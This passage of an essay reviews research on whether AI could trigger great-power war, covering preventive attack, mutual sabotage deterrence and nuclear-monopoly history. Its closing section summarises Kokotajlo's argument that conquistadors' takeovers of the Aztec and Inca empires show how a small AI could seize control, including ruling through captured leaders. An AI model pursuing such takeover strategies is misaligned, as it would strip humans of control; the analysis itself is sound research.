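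The four peaceful cases are Spain's rise past Portugal in the late fifteenth century, the American rise past Britain in the early twentieth, the Soviet challenge to the United States, and Germany's rise relative to Britain and France since 1990. The twelve wars include Britain against Germany in 1914 and the United States against Japan in 1941.

The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that it is unclear what counts as a case. Britain was the leading world power in the mid-nineteenth century and let Prussia unite Germany without a fight, but went to war with Germany half a century later. Allison could have counted these episodes as one case or two. Including the earlier episode as a separate, peaceful case would lower the share of wars to 12 in 17, or 71%. Someone who thought it absurd to treat Germany as a threat to Britain and France today could drop that case, which would raise the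 share to 12 in 15, or 80%.

Such changes barely alter the total, but the coding has deeper problems. Japan was not about to displace the United States in 1941, when the American economy was roughly five times as large. Britain, which Allison treats as the ruling power in 1914, was the last of the main participants to enter the war. If fear of a rising rival caused that war, it was mostly Germany's fear of Russia. The cases are also not independent, since Germany appears in four of them and the Habsburgs in three.

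The share of Allison's rivalries that ended in war, 75%, is not the probability of a war over AI, even if every case is sound. The rivalries lasted for decades, and most of the wars also had other causes, such as religion or a disputed throne. Both cases since 1945 have been peaceful. In a 2023 Foreign Affairs article on AI, Allison and Kissinger drew their lessons mainly from nuclear arms control.

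### How smaller wars could draw in the great powers

Sarajevo is also the standard example of a local conflict that spread. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether AI makes local conflicts more likely to spread. They consider civil wars, wars between smaller states, and proxy wars, in which a great power arms or pays others to fight.

The model of direct escalation multiplies four quantities: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join them on opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to defuse the pressure fail. It does not assign numbers to these, but an invented example shows why the last matters most. Suppose there are 60 smaller wars, great powers take opposite sides in 6 of them, and 3 of those create pressure to escalate. If leaders defuse the pressure 99% of the time, the expected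 number of great-power wars is 0.03. If they defuse it 95% of the time, the expected number is 0.15, five times as many. A small decline in how often leaders succeed would therefore raise the risk more than a large increase in the number of smaller wars.

Kempkey and colleagues' main current example of this route is the South China Sea, where a clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal could oblige the United States to defend the Philippines. AI could make such clashes worse if an autonomous weapon mistook a great power's ship for a target, or if shared surveillance drew a patron deeper into its client's war. AI could also shorten the time for decisions from hours to seconds. But it might improve early warning too, and Kempkey and colleagues think the overall increase in risk may be small.

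They also point to India and Pakistan, which they say now have great-power patrons on opposite sides for the first time. That is doubtful, because in the 1971 war the Soviet Union had a treaty with India, while the United States and China backed Pakistan. President Nixon also sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal. The war ended after thirteen days without a clash between the superpowers.

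Smaller wars can also damage relations between great powers without drawing them into the fighting. In Africa's Sahel, three military governments expelled French troops and turned to Russian paramilitaries. Azerbaijan attacked Armenian-held territory in 2023 while Russia, Armenia's patron, was fighting in Ukraine, and Armenia then moved closer to the West. Rivals may test a new patron's promises because nobody knows whether it will keep them. Kempkey and colleagues expect cheap drones to speed up these changes of patron, since a new patron would need fewer soldiers and less equipment to replace the old one. They also fear that fake video will make it harder for governments in a crisis to establish who did what. Much of their evidence on disinformation concerns its effects within countries, such as polarisation and domestic terrorism, and they present its effect on relations between great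 powers as a hypothesis.

Kempkey and colleagues also consider whether proxy wars could lead to a great-power war by serving as testing grounds for weapons. Ukraine's Avengers system uses AI to scan drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia shares what it learns in the war with China, Iran and North Korea, and other countries have increased their spending on autonomous weapons in response. Kempkey and colleagues think it nearly certain that such wars speed up military AI, but they leave open whether this makes a great-power war more likely. Cheap drones have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured attacks in Ukraine, which suggests that the technology may favour defenders. The paper cites Paul Scharre's argument that the competition is not really an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and military spending on it is modest, but it also cites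 research finding that arms races are most dangerous between existing rivals, such as the United States and China.

Observers can also draw the wrong lesson from a war used as a testing ground. European officers watched machine guns and trenches cause terrible losses in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905. Many concluded that infantry with enough courage could still take a defended position, because the Japanese had done so, and European armies attacked that way in 1914.

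### Proxy wars without a superpower war

Kempkey and colleagues concede that the Cold War is awkward for their argument, because none of its dozens of proxy wars led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They attribute this to successful crisis management under constant danger. Between 1977 and 1984, for example, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. These false alarms are evidence that nuclear forces were dangerous, but not that proxy wars increased the danger.

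None of the Cold War's proxy wars led to a war between the superpowers, but that does not rule out a serious risk that one could have. If there were fifty proxy wars and each had a 1% chance of causing a superpower war, the chance of avoiding one every time would still be about 60%. At a 6% chance each, it would be about 5%. The record therefore makes very high estimates implausible, but it is weak evidence on whether the true risk per war was 1% or almost nothing.

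The claim that the great powers never fought each other directly during the Cold War also depends on excluding Korea. American and Chinese troops fought each other there from 1950 to 1953, and the standard academic dataset on wars treats China as a major power from 1950. Soviet pilots also secretly fought American ones. The American government knew but kept quiet, apparently because public knowledge would have increased the pressure to retaliate. This fits Kempkey and colleagues' point that deniability can help great powers avoid a wider war. AI could strengthen deniability by making attacks harder to trace, or weaken it by improving surveillance so much that governments could no longer pretend not to know.

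The Cold War is an obvious precedent for people who expect the rivalry over AI to become ideological. John Owen's account of intervention in the Reformation fits the Cold War well, since each superpower feared that revolutions would spread. In Angola after 1975, Cuban troops and Soviet weapons supported a Marxist government against rebels backed by the United States and South Africa. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) includes a scenario called "Cold War 2", in which decentralised development of AGI strengthens America's rivals, especially China.

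The ideological part of the comparison holds only if local factions care which power's AI their country uses, or disagree about AI strongly enough to fight. There is little sign of either so far. It is easier to imagine factions fighting over land or political office, as they do now, and asking Washington or Beijing for autonomous weapons. That would resemble the Cold War's arms trade more than its ideological conflict.

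Proxy wars were disastrous even when they did not spread, killing millions of people in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere. The superpowers' caution did not bring peace to other countries. An old explanation is that by deterring all-out war, nuclear weapons can make smaller conflicts more likely, because each side expects the other to avoid escalating. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) applies this idea to AI.

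Several direct crises between nuclear powers also ended without war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy, who had recently read Barbara Tuchman's history of 1914, *The Guns of August*, told his brother that he did not want to repeat the mistakes it described. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war the United States put its forces on higher alert after the Soviet leader threatened to send troops to Egypt, and the crisis passed within days. The Irregular Warfare Center counts at least three nuclear crises that India and Pakistan have managed, in 1999, 2019 and 2025, and notes that both countries are now bringing AI into their armed forces.

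Near misses are hard to interpret because the crisis shows that the danger was real, but the peaceful ending shows that something held it back. The same difficulty applies to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which argues that imaginary doomsday scenarios have distracted the technology industry from a real one. Kennedy's case adds a complication, because a leader who heeds the warning of 1914 may help make a forecast of war wrong.

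### Six ways AI could cause a major war

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of the American think tank RAND, concludes that AI probably won't cause a major war. It also describes six ways AI could. AI might give a state an advantage that tempts it to attack, or lead a declining rival to start a preventive war. It might lead governments to expect smaller losses from war. Economic upheaval caused by AI might lead rulers to look for a foreign enemy. AI systems might take military action that nobody intended, or give leaders false or very hawkish advice.

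The researchers think none of these is likely to set off a major war directly, because the restraints that have worked before would still operate. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight can catch mistakes. These are strong reasons to doubt that an advantage in AI would tempt one nuclear power to invade another, but they are weaker if AI changes the restraints, as Kempkey and colleagues fear it might. Burdette and Demelash examine preventive war separately in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

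RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a dissertation that models a confrontation between major powers over a third country, finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely, partly by improving the prospects of success and lowering the economic cost. In the earlier example of the bargaining model, where war cost each side 15, the bargaining range ran from 45 to 75. If robots cut each side's cost to 5, the range shrinks to between 55 and 65. The two sides could then reach a settlement only if they disagreed by no more than 10 percentage points about A's chance of winning, down from 30. Between nuclear powers the effect would be much smaller, because robots would not reduce the harm of losing cities.

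Unintended action and bad advice can lead to a war that nobody wants, so deterrence gives less protection against them. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could amplify the blind spots in human judgement, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes the opposite view of the near future, though Slovic and Lin are also mainly worried about what people would do.

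### War as a distraction from unrest

A diversionary war is one that rulers start to distract people from trouble at home. The usual example is Argentina's military government, which faced strikes and protests in 1982 and seized the Falkland Islands from Britain. It lost the war and soon fell. If AI put millions out of work, a government might blame a foreign country and provoke a conflict to rally support.

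The evidence that this happens often is inconsistent. Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis (1997) studied 18 industrialised democracies and found no consistent link between poor economic conditions or elections and the start of international disputes. One possible reason is that other countries avoid provoking a leader who might welcome a fight. Unrest can also make a government more cautious abroad. Taylor Fravel (2005) found that China had offered concessions in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, and that it was most willing to do so when the government faced threats to its rule at home, such as the Tibetan revolt of 1959.

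Some historians have argued that Germany's rulers welcomed war in 1914 partly because they hoped it would weaken the Social Democrats, who had become the largest party in parliament. But the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told a Bavarian diplomat that June that a war would strengthen the Social Democrats and topple many thrones. By the end of 1918, the emperors of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia had all lost their thrones.

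## The American nuclear monopoly and the case for preventive attack

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own. Forecasters study these years because the first country to build superintelligence might also be tempted to attack its rivals before they catch up. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, suggests that the early Cold War may be the closest analogue to the rivalry over AI.

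In the 1940s the calls for war came from the country that was ahead. Most writers on AI worry more that the country falling behind would attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) even argues that rivals should be able to sabotage each other's AI projects, so that neither side tries to race ahead. The motive for attack is the same in both situations, because a leader about to lose its monopoly and a laggard about to face one both expect to become weaker.

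### The monopoly and the Baruch Plan

Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had already sent his scientists a description of the American plutonium bomb.

The American government first tried to prevent an arms race by agreement. In June 1946 its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mines, and its inspectors could go anywhere. No country could veto the punishment of a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only once this system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones, and discuss inspection afterwards. In December ten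 members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

The Baruch and Gromyko plans each required one side to trust the other. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own work and admit inspectors under Baruch's plan while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what was happening in Soviet laboratories. This was a commitment problem, but a better sequence of steps might not have solved it, because Stalin probably wanted his own bomb whatever the terms.

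### Why Truman did not attack

General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the American bomb, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would let no country except its firm allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's effort before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, famous as a pacifist, wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Hendrycks and colleagues mention his position in their discussion of AI.

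Calls for a preventive attack grew louder after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about four years before the date American intelligence had thought most likely. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the remark. A week later the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

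Truman also had practical reasons not to start a preventive war, which might have failed. The American stockpile held nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of Western Europe.

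The monopoly also gave the United States less power than one might expect. In June 1948 Stalin cut off the roads and railways to West Berlin, even though he had no atomic bomb. The Americans flew in food and coal until he lifted the blockade in May 1949. This is some evidence against the view that the first country with superintelligence would dominate all others. The analogy is limited, though, because the bomb was a single kind of weapon in short supply and a superintelligence might design many new kinds.

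The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that many American officials and officers took the idea of preventive war seriously well into the 1950s. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a note to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His government formally rejected preventive war the next year.

### How a coming shift in power can make attack pay

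Extending the earlier examples with A and B from a single bargain to four years shows why a declining country might attack. Suppose that A and B share a prize worth 100 in each year, and that a war now would settle who gets all 400. Each side has an even chance of winning today and would lose 10 from the fighting itself, so B can expect 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190 from fighting now. But from the second year on, A would win with probability 0.9.

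If B waits, a war over the remaining 300 will be worth only 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20 to it. A will know this, and if it bargains as hard as it can, it will leave B a total of only 20 over the last three years. To prevent an attack now, A can give B at most all of this year's 100. Peace is then worth at most 120 to B, less than the 190 it expects from war, so B attacks.

Both sides would have done better by sharing the prize equally for four years, which would give each of them 200. But from the second year, A could get 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 260 by fighting, compared with 150 by continuing to share, so B has no reason to believe that A would keep a promise to share, even a sincere one.

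The result changes if B thinks the shift is only 30% likely. If A doesn't grow stronger, a war in the second year will still be worth 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140 to B, and A will have to concede at least that much. Peace can then give B 100 + 0.7 × 140 + 0.3 × 20 = 204, so B waits. B attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than about 42% likely.

The losses from war matter just as much. If each side would lose 100 by fighting, a quarter of everything at stake, no matter who won, B could expect 0.5 × 400 − 100 = 100 from attacking. It could get the same without fighting by taking this year's prize, even if it got nothing afterwards. If the losses are that large or larger, B has no reason to attack, even if it is certain that A will become stronger.

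American leaders in the late 1940s expected a Soviet bomb, though most thought it would come later than it did, and they thought war would be very expensive. The example also makes attacking look better than it was by assuming that one war settles everything. The Harmon committee doubted that an atomic attack would, and most strikes on nuclear programmes since then have aimed only at delay.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes, and decisions not to strike

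On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would supply material for bombs. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate. It never rebuilt the reactor, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the raid led Saddam Hussein to turn a hesitant weapons effort into a determined, secret one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large enrichment programme that foreign governments had mostly missed.

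In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to stop a nuclear programme that turned out not to exist. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and by March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again. That month Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Those attacks show that a government at war will treat data centres as targets, although they had nothing to do with stopping AGI.

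China is the best-documented case of restraint. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would join or tolerate action against China's nuclear sites. Khrushchev was not interested. State Department planners argued that a Chinese bomb would hardly change the balance of power, and that an attack would delay China by a few years at most, after which it would rebuild in places that were harder to find. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one the next month. Five years later, after border clashes with China, Soviet diplomats asked how the United States would react to a Soviet strike. The Americans made clear that they opposed one, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

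The American government also drew up plans in 1994 to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but feared that the North would respond by shelling Seoul. Instead, it negotiated a freeze that lasted until 2002.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) studied decisions about whether to attack nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack a programme, or consider doing so, if they had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy interests diverged sharply from theirs. By those measures, China and the United States would each have some reason to worry about the other's AI. But the reactors that Israel destroyed belonged to countries with no nuclear weapons and little ability to hit back, and no government in these cases bombed the laboratories of a nuclear-armed great power.

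### RAND's estimate of the risk

In the RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash ask under what conditions AGI would tempt governments into preventive war. They build on research into war and nuclear proliferation, including Fearon's article and models of when states attack a rival's weapons programme. They conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

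*Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders (Clark, 2025), lists the four variables in the RAND analysis. One is the expected shift in power, including its size and speed. In the example, this is A's jump from 50% to 90%. The others are how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last includes the fear that the rival, once stronger, would make excessive demands without fighting. B would have no reason to attack if it expected A to keep sharing equally after the shift.

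According to RAND, the danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Clark finds this uncomfortable for people who advise governments, because a leader who learns how powerful AI may become is more likely to consider attacking a rival over it, yet keeping leaders ignorant seems reckless. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but also makes governments careless about losing control of AI.

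RAND also finds that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting AGI first. This seems plausible, because a government that already has AGI knows the technology works and may have new ways to attack with few losses. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack to preserve it. For RAND's finding to hold, AGI would have to make an attack much more likely to succeed than a handful of atomic bombs did.

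*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that an American superintelligence could make other countries' nuclear forces vulnerable, and that a rival might accept a serious risk of escalation to prevent this. The rival could attack data centres and chip factories with cyber weapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear ones, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think the option of a non-nuclear attack makes a strike more likely, because the attacker may expect a milder response. The "trap" is that the belief used to justify a race, that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, would also give the loser a reason to attack.

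Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and they are unsure that an attack could eliminate a rival's AI programme. But they don't rule out an attack. Kennedy accepted some risk of nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do the same if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They are also concerned about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status is already in dispute. A crisis there could become a war partly over AI without anyone deciding to launch a preventive strike on a laboratory.

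The disagreement is mostly about what leaders will believe. Katzke and Futerman describe what a rival would do if it were convinced that superintelligence would soon end its security. RAND's low estimate also accounts for the possibility that leaders may not be convinced. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty could make the danger seem greater, or could discourage leaders from taking a terrible risk to avoid something vague and distant. In the example, B attacks if it estimates the chance of a shift at 45% and waits if it estimates 40%, but no government could estimate the effects of AGI that precisely.

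### Mutual sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war it could not survive. Under MAIM, no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They think this deterrence already exists by default, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and that governments should make it more stable.

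The sabotage would begin with covert measures and cyberattacks. If those failed, some leaders might consider bombing data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. In dire circumstances, states might threaten targets unrelated to AI. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post on LessWrong, praises Hendrycks and colleagues for discussing such attacks openly.

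Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, the threat of punishment for a nuclear attack, which works if neither side ever has to carry it out. But MAIM is a threat of preventive attack on something a country is building on its own territory. Governments would have to judge when a rival's research had gone too far, and then act before it was too late.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If China carried out such attacks, he estimates a 60% chance that the United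 States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described.

Delaney's figures also imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, though he doesn't calculate it. That need not mean nuclear war, since the Americans might repair the damage and carry on. But anyone attracted by the 25% chance of successful deterrence has to weigh it against this risk. The estimates are also one researcher's judgement, and small changes to them matter. If each of the three probabilities behind the 25% were ten points lower, the chance of success would fall to 15%.

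Several objections concern when to attack. No single event comparable to a missile launch would show that a country had crossed a line, so the United States could add computing power a little at a time and never give China a clear reason to act. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter, as when Russian pilots near NATO airspace don't know exactly what would get them shot down. An attacker could also escalate gradually, starting with cyberattacks and leaving time to negotiate.

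China might prefer to follow closely behind instead of attacking, perhaps by stealing American models. It might fail to foresee what superintelligence could do, because influential people there seem more doubtful than Americans that current methods will lead to it. Or the Americans might think China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" came to nothing, and a bluff that isn't believed can lead to the war it was meant to prevent.

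### Where AI differs from the bomb

#### Progress that outsiders cannot see

A nuclear test is hard to hide. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific, and within weeks the US government knew that the Soviet Union had a bomb. AI development has no step that is as easy to detect. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might even enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems.

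Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) explain how secrecy can lead to preventive war. If a country's rivals can see an arms programme that would greatly shift the balance of power, the threat of preventive war should deter the country from starting it. But a country that can hide its programme may try to finish it before anyone notices. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on weak evidence, even when there is no programme. Debs and Monteiro apply this theory to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a country could attack a rival that was not trying to build superintelligence.

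American intelligence misjudged when the Soviet Union would first test an atomic bomb because it could not see how close the Soviet project was to building one. Progress in AI would be similarly hard to judge, since a rival could see a project's data centres but not how close it was to a breakthrough.

#### Private developers

The American government owned the bomb programme, but companies lead AI development in the United States, so a government promise does not directly limit what they build. A foreign government may ignore this distinction. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power, according to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). The Pentagon gave that view some basis in 2025 when it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts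 worth up to $200 million.

Private ownership also widens the damage an attack could do. Bombing a plutonium plant damages a weapons programme, but bombing a commercial data centre could also cut off hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses. Delaney warns that the victim might see this as a bigger escalation than the attacker intended.

#### Gradual gains

In the arithmetic above, A's chance of winning jumped from 50% to 90% in a single year. Suppose it instead rises to 60% in the second year, 75% in the third and 90% in the fourth. A can now keep the peace by giving B 80 in the first year, 70 in the second, 40 in the third and nothing in the fourth. The total is 190, which is what B could expect from war at the start. In each later year, the amount B has yet to receive also equals what it could expect from fighting. A keeps 210, more than it would get from war. A ends up as strong as it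 did after the one-year jump, but B no longer has a reason to attack.

If AI keeps improving in small steps and spreads slowly through armies and economies, governments would have this kind of room to bargain, which is also RAND's view of slow diffusion. If AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, the situation would look more like the sudden jump. Delaney adds that the risk of sabotage is greatest when the change takes months or a few years, because an extremely fast breakthrough might give a rival no time to react and very slow progress might never give anyone a decisive lead.

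#### Nuclear arsenals that survive

China and Russia can strike American cities with nuclear weapons today, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1948, so a preventive attack by or against the United States would be far more destructive than the one Truman rejected. In the example's terms, the cost of war would be well above 100.

Those arsenals may also limit how much power AI can shift. Fearon, who doubts that a disarming strike would work, adds in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that defenders could isolate their command systems from outside networks and deliver warheads in other ways. He argues that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear peer. He is more worried that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, whose work Rodriguez summarises,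 likewise argue that a country leading in AI could not coerce one able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Goldstein and Peter Salib are more pessimistic in a 2025 commentary on LawAI's website, where they expect countries that fear losing their nuclear deterrent to run great risks to preserve it. The example can be extended to show why. In it, B at worst gets nothing more after the shift. If B also expected a stronger A to destroy something worth another 100 to it, such as its independence, B would attack if its losses from war were below 200, instead of 100. The most dangerous case is a government that trusts its arsenal today but expects it to be useless in a few years. Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that such a government could feel it had to strike first.

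### Promising restraint

If fear of future domination makes an attack worthwhile, the leading country could try to remove that fear. Patell and Guest propose that the United States promise never to threaten its rivals' survival, even if AI would let it do so easily. They argue that the promise would serve American interests because a war with a near-equal would be terrible even for the winner.

The promise would not have to be fully convincing. A rival has a reason to attack only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Suppose the rival thinks the first is 70% likely, the second 70% likely if the first is true, and the third 90% likely if both are. The chance of all three is then 44%, just above the 42% at which B attacked in the example. If American assurances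 cut the last figure from 90% to 70%, the combined chance falls to 34% and the rival waits. Patell and Guest also point out that a promise need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

Making even a partial promise credible is difficult. One obstacle is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, in which a country that gains overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation, or about sums of money that seem large today. Intentions can also change, because a cautious president may have an aggressive successor and because power may alter what leaders want. Making sacrifices in advance to show good intentions helps little. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from being left alone until it is ready, so it would willingly make the same sacrifices.

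Patell and Guest hope that many modest measures would add up. American AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand a greater say over first strikes and covert action. But users regularly get models to do things their developers forbade, and a foreign government would struggle to verify that the United States had no secret model without such rules. Congress is also a weak safeguard. The Trump administration said it did not need congressional approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran, and justified them partly as defence of another country. Patell and Guest note that a future government could justify an AI-enabled attack in the same way.

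Patell and Guest also consider letting another country hold valuable American assets hostage. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This would change American incentives directly, without relying on what others think of the United States. A country strong enough to crush its rivals might also be able to retake the chips, but it would have to do both at once. Patell and Guest admit that Washington is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

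As an alternative to MAIM, Mazarr proposes combining mutual restraint with assurances and more resilient societies. Mutual promises are easier to accept than one-sided ones, but they face the same difficulty once one side pulls ahead. Baruch and Gromyko could not agree on which side should give up an advantage first, even though they were arguing about bombs and uranium mines, which inspectors could have found.

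Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose a smaller first step: a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example with separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. A rival that could tell the two apart would have less reason to treat every data centre as a weapon. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because members could sell to governments and enter markets closed to others. The proposal's weakness is that a powerful civilian model might be useful for war without modification.

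*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. The earlier RAND study also recommends dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, because rivals are less tempted to launch an attack that is unlikely to work. Unlike promises, these measures don't depend on a rival's trust, but they do nothing to reduce the danger that humans lose control of AI.

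Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. According to Delaney, supporters of mutual sabotage should want, among other things, remote data centres that a rival could destroy with few deaths, and security loose enough to let foreign spies see what is happening inside. Supporters of an American race to superintelligence should instead want hardened sites and training spread over many locations. A rival watching the United States bury its data centres could not easily tell whether the Americans were preparing to survive an attack or to race ahead. If it feared the latter, it might attack before the work was finished.

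## The European conquest of the Americas

Most of the wars forecast so far would be between people. Writers who think AI systems themselves might attack humanity have fewer precedents, and several cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru. An AI system that attacked would start out hugely outnumbered, with no army and no territory. The Spanish conquistadors also began with tiny forces far from home, yet within fifteen years they had overthrown the two largest empires in the Americas.

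### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), compares AI takeover to European conquests in detail. It responds to people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it became stronger than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million subjects, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake. Cortés entered the city as a guest and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. He had defied the governor of Cuba, who sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove him out with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000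 to 200,000 indigenous allies, and the city fell that August.

Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just after an epidemic and a civil war had ravaged it. He invited the emperor, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed his escort and captured him. Pizarro issued orders through Atahualpa for months, killed him, and then ruled through other Inca nobles. The Spanish crushed the last resistance in 1572.

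Kokotajlo guessed from these two cases that there would be others, searched, and found Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander he had never heard of. Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque completed the plan between 1506 and 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513 and secured Hormuz only in 1515.

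Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if the force is divided, knows little about the place it is invading, and has only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents. An AI might therefore not need miraculous weapons to do the same. He imagines a war between people who take advice from AI systems and people who don't, which ends with the AI advisers in charge. He adds that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

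### Better weapons

Kokotajlo doubts that technology was the whole explanation. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would not have conquered Mexico. After reading more history, he ranked horses as the most useful Spanish technology, ahead of steel armour, steel weapons and guns. Many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for the quilted cotton that Aztec soldiers wore. But he came to think that the 13 small warships the Spanish built for the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been necessary for victory.

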